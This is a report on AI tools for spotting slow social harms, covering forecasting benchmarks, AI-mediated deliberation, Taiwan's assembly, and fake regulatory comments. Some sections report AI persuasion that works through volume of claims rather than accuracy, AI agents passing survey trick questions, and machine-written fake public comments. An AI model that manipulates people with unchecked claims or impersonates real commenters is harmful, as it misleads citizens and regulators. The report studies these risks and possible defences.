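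Anthropic is an extreme case. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August their company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, counting only the agents that staff directed themselves. They suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other firms. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. That share could fall without anyone losing a job, so a register of lay-offs might not have recorded the change.

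A company can count the people it dismisses, but it has to guess how many it would have hired without AI. Six of the start-ups that Anthropic's economists interviewed estimated that they would need four times as many staff without it, and no inspector could check that. Employers may also have reasons to misreport. Cappelli says employers tell him that AI is mainly an excuse for lay-offs they wanted to make anyway, and such firms would blame AI for too many lay-offs. A firm that feared bad publicity would report no lay-offs caused by AI.

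Governments might learn more by asking employers only for facts they already know, such as which AI tools they have bought, when they started using them, and how many people they hired into a first job in each occupation. Researchers could then compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times, which would help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Firms that adopt AI early may still be unusual in other ways. The Stanford team can't make such comparisons while ADP keeps its customers' names secret.

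## AI forecasts and policy analysis

Payroll records and surveys show job losses only after they happen, but a good forecast could warn a government beforehand. AI systems can now forecast some events about as well as the best people can, but most of those events happen within a few months, and slow harms take years.

### How a language model makes a forecast

Suppose a labour ministry wants to know whether the ten largest accounting firms will advertise fewer than 3,000 trainee posts next year. A language model could guess from memory, but the best systems follow a longer procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models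 then make forecasts, and another uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

Many good systems begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. If trainee advertisements have fallen this far in three of the past 20 years, the forecast starts at 15%, and the news might raise or lower it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports a survey of people who had entered forecasting bots in a tournament. Of the 15 best prize-winners, 40% had programmed their bots to calculate base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners.

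Most of the winners also combined several forecasts. If five runs of a system give 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60%, the median is 20%, so the 60% from a run that misread a press release has little effect. The developer can then correct for habitual over- or under-confidence. If events that the system rates at 70% happen 80% of the time, a simple formula can push its later forecasts further from 50%.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three sub-programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. Its report mentioned the 200 or more viruses that cause colds and the low demand for daily nasal sprays. It also noted that the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the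 population, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate. Changes in many of the slow harms from AI may be hard to demonstrate for the same reason.

### Scoring a probability

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose the ministry's system gives an 80% chance that advertisements will fall below 3,000. If they do, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if they don't, it scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Ten forecasts of 80%, of which eight come true, average 0.16. Someone who answered 50% to every question would average 0.25.

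Under this rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters worsen their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. A forecaster who believes that something is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.30 if she says she is certain. Statisticians call such rules proper, and Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that such rules discourage unjustified confidence.

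ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, now converts the result into a Brier Index. On this scale a perfect forecaster gets 100% and an uninformed guess gets 50%, as the research group Epoch AI explains. The published figures fit a simple formula:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in spring 2026, superforecasters had an error score of about 0.039 on one set of questions, and the best AI had about 0.059. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, describes this as an error rate about 50% larger. On the index scale, the scores are 80.3 and 75.8, which means the typical error was about 20 percentage points for the superforecasters and 24 for the AI.

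### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench's software uses databases to generate some questions, such as whether a share price or an interest rate will be higher on a given date, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In late 2025 the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By the following spring the gap had narrowed to 0.017, and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

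In July the institute announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was statistically indistinguishable from them, with a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also passed this test, but by a smaller margin, with p-values around 0.15.

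Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from 2024, when individual superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to say this, but the institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

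Another objection is that some systems copy market prices. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the prediction-market price for each question, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none clearly beat the market price after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, so the criticism applies to people as well. The criticism still matters for slow harms, because there may be no market on whether citizens are losing influence over decisions, and a system that depends on market prices would then have nothing to copy.

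Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by asking its own top forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer the same new questions as the bots each season. It hides their answers from the bots. A score of zero means the ten best bots, as a team, did as well as the Pros, and a negative score means they did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these figures:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
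|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to rule out chance, but that doesn't prove the teams were equal. According to Metaculus, the results on the 99 questions both teams answered in the spring season were compatible with anything from a modest win for the Pros to a smaller one for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

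AI also won an open competition for the first time that summer. Bots took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). A forecaster who works with one of the AI companies warns in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that such results are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

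The evidence suggests that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on this kind of question. They are also much cheaper, which may matter more for monitoring. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The best prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 a question. At that price, a ministry could update forecasts for 1,000 indicators for $1,400 a month, which no human team could do.

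### Questions that take decades to answer

Typical questions in the spring Metaculus tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but the questions resolved so far are mostly the shortest.

A forecaster can do very well on short-term questions and still miss a slow harm. If trainee jobs fall by 1% a month, someone who predicts no change every month is off by only 1% each time, but after ten years about 70% of the jobs are gone. Metaculus tells the language models it tests that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for a question about the next quarter but riskier for one about the next decade.

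Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look, even where there is plenty of data. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) tested how well different models could predict company accounts. The best language model explained 32.5% of the variation in the results one quarter ahead, but only 7.8% 20 quarters ahead. The share explained by a specialist model fell less, from 38.0% to 23.7%. Few social trends are recorded as regularly as company accounts, which are published in much the same form every quarter.

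Developers could test long-range forecasting on the past, for instance by asking a model what it would have predicted in 2006 about 2026, but the model has already read about what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcome. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal test would use an AI with no knowledge of modern events. Even that test would show only how well the AI predicted the changes that did occur in one period of history.

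*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that researchers can check whether forecasts are consistent at once but must wait for events to check whether they are accurate. For example, if a system gives a 30% chance that half of all trainee posts will vanish by 2030 and a 20% chance that they will vanish by 2035, at least one forecast is wrong, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035. A ministry could use consistency checks to reject some bad long-range forecasts today, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

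### Underestimating AI itself

Forecasts of slow harm from AI depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Astral Codex Ten writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated this every year. One failure it cites is their summer 2026 forecast, which gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the famous mathematics problems known as the Millennium Problems that year.

Specialist knowledge may not make forecasts more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of their short-term forecasts and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is substantially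 underestimating progress in AI. Superforecasters may also have underestimated it. In February 2026 the median superforecaster on that panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably matched them. The forecast could still turn out to be right, because it was about when AI would beat superforecasters, not match them.

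Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations from people in the field for forecasters' errors about AI. One is bad luck. Advances in AI tend to come together, so a forecaster who was too cautious about one would be too cautious about most, and a long list of errors may amount to a single mistake. The other is that the usual method, forecasting from past base rates, works poorly when the computing power used for AI keeps growing. Someone with a theory about the effects of that growth might have predicted better.

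If experts regularly underestimate AI, better tools could help a lot, and governments have a strong reason to want them. But today's AI forecasters have made the same mistake, probably because they use the same method. Telling them to assume faster progress does not solve the problem. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the models then raise every AI-related estimate without working out what faster progress would imply. A ministry that relied on such forecasts might therefore overestimate how much of the response window was left.

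### Choosing warning signs in advance

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposed another approach, first published in 2021, for identifying which developments people should watch for. The paper criticised surveys that ask experts only for dates, because the answers don't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds.

In their method, researchers first ask experts from several fields to name milestones on the way to an important change. The experts then draw a diagram with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first makes progress on the second possible. The milestones that lead to many others are called canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

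For trainee accountants, the milestones might include software completing a routine audit without correction, insurers agreeing to cover such audits, and clients refusing to pay for a junior's time. If the insurers' decision affects most of the other milestones, the ministry should follow the insurance market closely, even though that market doesn't measure employment. The ministry could also ask an AI system each month how likely an insurer is to cover such audits within a year. This replaces a question about the 2030s with a series of short-term questions, which AI is good at answering and whose answers the ministry can score.

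The diagram depends on the judgment of the experts who draw it, and experts who underestimate AI could leave out the most important milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype and caution that attaching numbers to very broad questions can give a false sense of certainty. They wanted the method's warnings partly to give the public time to discuss what it wants from AI, before the experts' forecasts come to look inevitable.

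### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose an AI system tells the ministry there is a 70% chance that the number of trainee posts will fall by a fifth next year. The government responds with a subsidy, and firms keep hiring, so the number doesn't fall. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have got, although it may have been the most useful one the ministry received all year. If the ministry chose its forecasting system by score alone, it could end up with one that gives no useful warnings.

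A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. Students who read that accountancy has no future may study something else, and firms that can't find good applicants may then buy software sooner than planned. The forecast would score well partly because it had influenced the outcome. Such forecasts could start the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people who expect automation stop investing in skills. A single forecasting tool that millions of people trusted would have more influence of this kind than any newspaper columnist.

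Xu and colleagues list the feedback between published forecasts and the outcomes they predict as an unsolved problem. A founder of the forecasting company Preseen expects AI systems to dominate consumer prediction markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If those systems also use market prices to make their forecasts, a ministry that consulted both the market and an AI forecaster would have fewer independent opinions than it thought.

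The ministry can avoid part of the difficulty by asking for two forecasts, one if it does nothing and one if it introduces the subsidy. It then scores only the forecast whose condition came true. Asking for both forecasts is also a basic form of policy analysis, because it lets the ministry compare the likely results of different policies.

### Would the policy work?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these conditional forecasts in about 2025 and found that they were significantly less accurate than on ordinary questions. Its experts told Astral Codex Ten in late 2026 that AI was probably improving gradually but still behind the best superforecasters. The experts were working on a better test.

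Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about what its policy does, because governments tend to act when things are already going badly. Suppose that in half of all years hiring is collapsing and in the other half it is normal. The government subsidises first jobs in 90% of the bad years and 10% of the normal ones. The chance that hiring falls further the next year is:

| | With subsidy | Without subsidy |
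|---|---|---|
| When hiring is already collapsing | 60% | 80% |
| In normal years | 5% | 10% |
| All years together | 55% | 17% |

The subsidy reduces the risk that hiring will fall in both situations. But a correct answer to the question "if the government subsidises jobs, will hiring fall?" would be 55%, more than three times the figure without a subsidy. A minister who saw only the bottom row might cancel a policy that works.

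The remedy is to compare forecasts made under the same conditions, by telling the forecaster the state of hiring, interest rates and anything else that might affect both the decision and the result. Ten such factors, each with two possible values, make 1,024 combinations. That is too many to ask a person to forecast, but an AI system could forecast them all for a little more money. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company already tries something similar, though no study has measured how well the method works. Such a study would be hard to do in the real world, since nobody can rerun a year without the subsidy. The institute is therefore using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

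A useful forecast also requires a sensible question. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems wrote questions about data that didn't exist, didn't specify what would count as a yes, and missed the political context that made a question useful. The head of Mantic, another forecasting company, told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced models can now devise their own questions. Mantic has worked for the British government, so officials already have some chance to test that claim.

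### Quicker analysis and sooner decisions

Sorting what people say about a policy needs less judgement than predicting the policy's effects, and governments have figures for the cost and accuracy of doing this with AI. Consult, the UK tool that sorted comments on the water industry, cost about half a penny a comment. Its F1 scores against human experts were around 0.8. The F1 score combines the share of the tool's labels that the experts had also given with the share of the experts' labels that the tool found. If both shares are 80%, and the experts put 1,000 comments under "bills are too high", the tool would also put about 1,000 there, but it would miss about 200 of the experts' comments and include about 200 others.

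Such errors may cancel out for a minister who wants to know roughly how many people complained about bills. They matter more when a comment is valuable because it is rare. Suppose 30 small suppliers explain that a proposed rule would be impossible to follow in remote areas. Losing six at random would do little harm, but a tool that filed all 30 under "other" could still score 0.8 overall. Reading stakeholders' submissions by hand, as the water review did, guards against this, at least when the warning comes from a recognised organisation rather than a member of the public.

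Time saved on the analysis is easier to establish than time saved on the decision. Faster analysis shortens the decision lag only when other people are waiting for it. In the Cambridge trial the tool saved the planners about 18 hours, or two and a half working days, which would be hard to notice in a plan that took three years to adopt. A tool could save more time in a national consultation, but the law might not change any sooner. Suppose the analysis takes three months by hand, negotiations with the finance ministry take another four, and the bill then waits for a place in the parliamentary timetable. If the next place is in October, the law changes on the same day whether the bill is ready in April with the tool or in July without it.

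The UK runs enough consultations to measure whether the tool leads to faster decisions. It could use the tool on a random half of them and compare how long each group took from the close of the consultation to the decision. It could also count how often ministers changed their plans in response, in case faster analysis made it easier to ignore people. If the decisions came no sooner, the tool might still be worth having for the money it saves, but it would not have helped correct harms earlier.

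A government might also use AI to draft regulations, but faster drafting could lead to delays later. Suppose AI cuts four months from the drafting of a regulation, but its less careful wording raises the chance that a court strikes the regulation down from 5% to 20%, and starting again takes two years. The extra risk adds an average delay of 3.6 months (15% of 24), which nearly cancels the time saved. To judge such a tool, officials would have to ask lawyers to look for errors in AI and human drafts without telling them which were which, compare the number of errors found, and then track how both sets of regulations fared in court.

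## AI-assisted public deliberation

Even a government that can analyze a problem quickly may have to wait for the public to decide what it wants. In the early 2000s, Americans began to object that the rules for allocating donated kidneys treated some patients unfairly. Experts, patients and advocates debated the rules over several rounds of consultation and, after 20 years, agreed on a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by the team behind a system called the Habermas Machine, discusses whether AI could make such consultations much faster.

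The essay starts from the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that it is hard to have mass participation, equal influence and careful thought at once. A referendum includes everyone equally but doesn't require careful thought. An online forum is open to all and full of argument, but organised groups can dominate it. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence and have an equal say, but it is expensive and can't seat a million people. AI might ease the problem because it can read what thousands of people write.

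### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes a system named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Without the participants ever talking to one another, the system acts like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes wording that everyone might accept.

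Typically, five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each has five minutes to write an opinion of up to 200 words. A language model, trained on statements that earlier groups rated highly, drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts, and the software treats these predictions as votes.

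Suppose the question is whether the state should pay firms to hire trainees, and there are only three drafts. Draft A supports a subsidy for all firms, draft B supports one for small firms with a review after two years, and draft C opposes any subsidy. The model predicts these rankings:

| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | A | B | C |
| Chloe | B | A | C |
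| Dev and Ella | C | B | A |

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each. But the Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting that compares options in pairs. B beats A by three votes to two, because Chloe, Dev and Ella prefer it, and beats C by three to two, because Anna, Ben and Chloe do. B therefore wins, although only Chloe ranks it first. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written them all.

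The software runs this election several times, so participants see several winning drafts. They rank these themselves, and their rankings decide the group's statement. Each person then writes a private critique of it, which might say that two years is too long to wait for a review. The system uses the critiques to write new statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

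### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each group to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but not fairer or better at including the minority view.

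The system modestly outperformed amateur mediators, but this doesn't show that it would beat a professional mediator. The comparison also left out the critique stage, which is important because participants in the main experiments preferred the statement revised after critique to the original about two-thirds of the time.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. On average, the score rose by about eight points after the discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change when people read one another's opinions without a mediator. It rose similarly when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation brings people together and that AI's main contribution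 is to make it cheap.

The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while a person needed several minutes. This saves little time in a 15-minute round, but it would save more with larger groups. The average opinion was 65 words long, so 1,000 people would write 65,000 words, which would take a human mediator more than four hours to read once. Tessler and colleagues think newer models could handle a thousand opinions at a time, but they tested only groups of up to five.

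*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save participants a lot of time, but it would also hand over to AI one of the ways people influence government, a step towards the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

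The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly in spring 2023, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the AI's statements caused the shifts.

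The assembly left out the stages in which members normally gather facts and question experts, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If five people all wrongly believe that immigration is why graduates can't find work, the system may write them an excellent statement of that belief. It can shorten the decision lag once people know what is causing a harm, but it does little to help them find the cause.

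Much of the later discussion has asked whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not argue that deliberation should be designed to end in consensus. A system that rewards agreement may smooth over a disagreement that people needed to have. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Tessler and colleagues accept that their participants missed the chance to get to know one another, but reply that a group statement can also record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

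### Taiwan's assembly and its anti-fraud law

The best-known consultation of this kind that seems to have led quickly to a law took place in Taiwan. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says that more than 85% of a citizens' assembly were happy with a package of measures against fake advertisements and the rest could live with it. Tang also says that the measures became law within two months, and that scams using deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or videos of real people) to sell investments later fell by more than 94%.

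The official record is slower and less tidy. According to the Ministry of Justice, the government had published an anti-fraud strategy in July 2022, nearly two years before the assembly, and strengthened it in 2023. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reported the cabinet's approval of a package for online platforms, and the lawyers Tseng and Yang, in *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*, give the date on which it passed the legislature. The main steps in 2024 were:

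| Date | Step | Days since the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | The citizens' assembly meets | 0 |
| 17 April | The digital ministry discusses the results with technology companies | 25 |
| 9 May | The cabinet approves the draft anti-fraud law | 47 |
| 12 July | The legislature passes it | 111 |
| 31 July | The law takes effect | 130 |

So the law took nearly four months, which is still fast. Tang's figure of two months fits either the cabinet's approval of the draft or a separate change to the electronic signatures law in May, which Tang also mentions.

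The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes a discussion of how large platforms should use AI against misinformation and whether they should regulate themselves. Scam advertising wasn't the assembly's subject either, and none of the proposals for which the ministry published results mentions advertisements. The ministry later linked the assembly to the anti-fraud bill, writing that the bill's rule on labelling deepfake advertisements matched what the public expected.

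Officials also seem to have known what they wanted. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, Tang said the ministry would soon be in charge of advertising platforms and would require advertisers to prove their identity with a digital signature. The transcript archive SayIt (2024) dates the conversation to 27 March, four days after the assembly.

The assembly's organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, received 1,760 valid replies and chose people to match the population by sex, age and region. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 447 people took part and 436 completed surveys before and after. They met online in 44 groups. Software from Stanford University timed the speakers, set the speaking order, encouraged quiet members to talk and produced live transcripts.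 According to the ministry, people did the rest. A project team wrote the briefing booklet with advice from seven experts, and participants put their questions to human specialists.

AI helped to run 44 conversations at once, but it didn't propose the policies or find a compromise between opposing camps. Compromise was hardly needed, since most participants already agreed. Support for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI was about 90% before the discussions and 85.5% after them. The biggest change was in support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, which fell from 83% to 56%. An ordinary opinion poll would have shown that this policy was popular, but not that many of its supporters would change their minds after an afternoon's discussion.

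The law has had an effect. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* reports that in September 2024 the ministry named four foreign advertising platforms that had to comply, and then proposed rules on removing fraudulent advertisements quickly and checking advertisers' identities. Tang says that Facebook has since paid fines of nearly NT$20 million. But scam advertisements still appear, and TikTok removed 45,063 of them in response to official reports in the six months to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang's 94% refers only to deepfake investment scams, and part of that fall could be due to fraudsters switching to other types of scam.

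Taiwan shows that a government can consult a cross-section of the public in weeks and legislate within months. It is weaker evidence that AI shortened the decision lag, because the government had already chosen its target. The problem was also easier than most slow harms, since a scam has a culprit and victims know they have lost money.

### A million votes in Bowling Green

In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county held a larger and looser consultation on what residents wanted over the next 25 years. They used Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on other people's, while software groups those who vote alike. Nearly 8,000 people took part in about a month, and together they submitted some 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a part of Google, then used language models to sort the ideas by topic and summarise where people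 agreed. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them.

A town meeting could not have collected as much, but each person voted on only a small part of the list. A million votes spread evenly over 4,000 ideas gives each idea 250 votes, enough to estimate its support to within about five percentage points if the voters were typical of the town. They may not have been, because they chose to take part.

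People also agree more easily with an idea when they aren't asked what they would give up for it. Residents wanted more medical specialists nearby, for example, and few people would vote against that. A vote on whether to pay for them with higher taxes or a smaller road budget would probably have been much closer. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* makes the related criticism that tools built around votes on separate statements can miss people's reasons. Correcting a slow harm usually requires somebody to give something up, so a list of popular ideas helps a government but isn't enough for it to make a decision.

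### Whose views survive the summary

Like software that sorts comments, a tool that summarises opinions can lose the rare ones. The Habermas Machine did well at keeping minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of the divided groups, and their opinions carried 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, according to a measure of how close the texts were to each side. The increase came from their critiques. A tool that writes one summary and never shows it to the people it summarises can't be corrected in this way.

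The result also comes from very small groups. One dissenter in a group of five has a fifth of the votes in the simulated election, but thirty people in a consultation of 10,000 would have 0.3%, and a statement that ignored them would lose almost no support. The essay by the system's designers notes that they could change the counting rule to give minorities more weight, but then somebody has to decide how much, and for whom. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues more generally that asking for a fair process moves the problem from choosing the right values to defining what is fair.

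Another concern in the essay is that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. If so, these people's votes in the simulated election would more often misrepresent their views. The participants' real rankings limit the damage, but participants can rank only the drafts the system shows them.

Other people never take part. In Taiwan, fewer than one in 100 of those who received a text message sent a valid reply. The organisers matched participants to the population by sex, age and region, but about 88% had a degree and 93% used a computer or the internet for work. They were well placed to discuss AI on large platforms, but they might have known little about how AI was changing warehouse work.

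Even a representative group may have no power. Taiwan's ministry wrote that the citizens' opinions could serve as "references" for the authorities, which left officials free to ignore them. Assemblies without binding power are easy to hold, but the time they can save is limited, and they add a step to the process if a legislature repeats the argument from the beginning.

### AI that argues for one side

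A mediator tries to find what people already agree on, but the same technology can also be used to change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, without knowing which it was. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterward they rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

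The AI systems beat every kind of human opponent:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points on the 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by only one point, which could be chance. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a non-political chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers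 from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave about 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what they heard was false.

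Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a campaigner may find it much harder to hold anyone's attention for 14 minutes. Still, the initial effect is strong enough to matter if people vote on the day of the conversation. For example, a company that opposed a rule on AI could offer assembly members a free "research assistant" on the morning of the vote.

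Given the result with the slowed-down AI, organisers who let AI systems take part could limit the length and speed of messages and have someone check the claims. They could also wait a few weeks and ask people again before treating a change of opinion as settled, though that would use up some of the time AI had saved. Hackenburg and colleagues point out another risk, which speed limits would not remove. If both sides of a debate use the same few AI systems, the companies that supply them gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

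### Fake comments to regulators

In the United States, federal agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and anyone can comment. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Many used real people's names without their knowledge. The findings came more than three years after the commission voted for the repeal in December 2017, too late to affect the decision.

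Those comments mostly came from templates, so analysts could look for repeated phrases, but AI can avoid that repetition. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Over four days, his program sent 1,001 differently worded comments to the federal website, 55% of the 1,810 that arrived. He then trained 108 people on easier examples and asked them to tell his comments from real ones. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing. He told the agency which comments were his so that it could disregard them.

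If officials had used software to sort those 1,810 comments into themes, it could have reported a majority that didn't exist, however accurately it sorted them, because the problem was in the comments themselves.

Weiss recommended puzzles that are hard for machines, like those many websites already use. These were a reasonable defence in 2019, but they are weaker now that AI agents pass nearly all the trick questions in online surveys. Agencies can email a sample of commenters to ask whether they wrote the comment, though a fraudster who controls the email addresses can answer yes. They can also check identities, which has the same drawback as in surveys. In Taiwan's method, the organisers choose whom to invite, so a campaigner can't add a thousand voices by writing a program. But someone who has noticed a harm that the organisers haven't thought of can't join unless invited.

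American agencies are supposed to judge public comments on a proposed rule by their arguments, not their number, so a large number of fake comments shouldn't be enough to change a rule. But a fake comment can describe an invented experience, such as a woman losing her health insurance, and the official reading it has no quick way to find out whether she exists.

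## How much of the delay lies in detection

Most of the AI tools discussed so far would help people notice or explain a harm sooner. Some researchers who study wars and famines would expect this to help little. In their experience, governments often fail to act on clear warnings, so most of the delay comes after detection.

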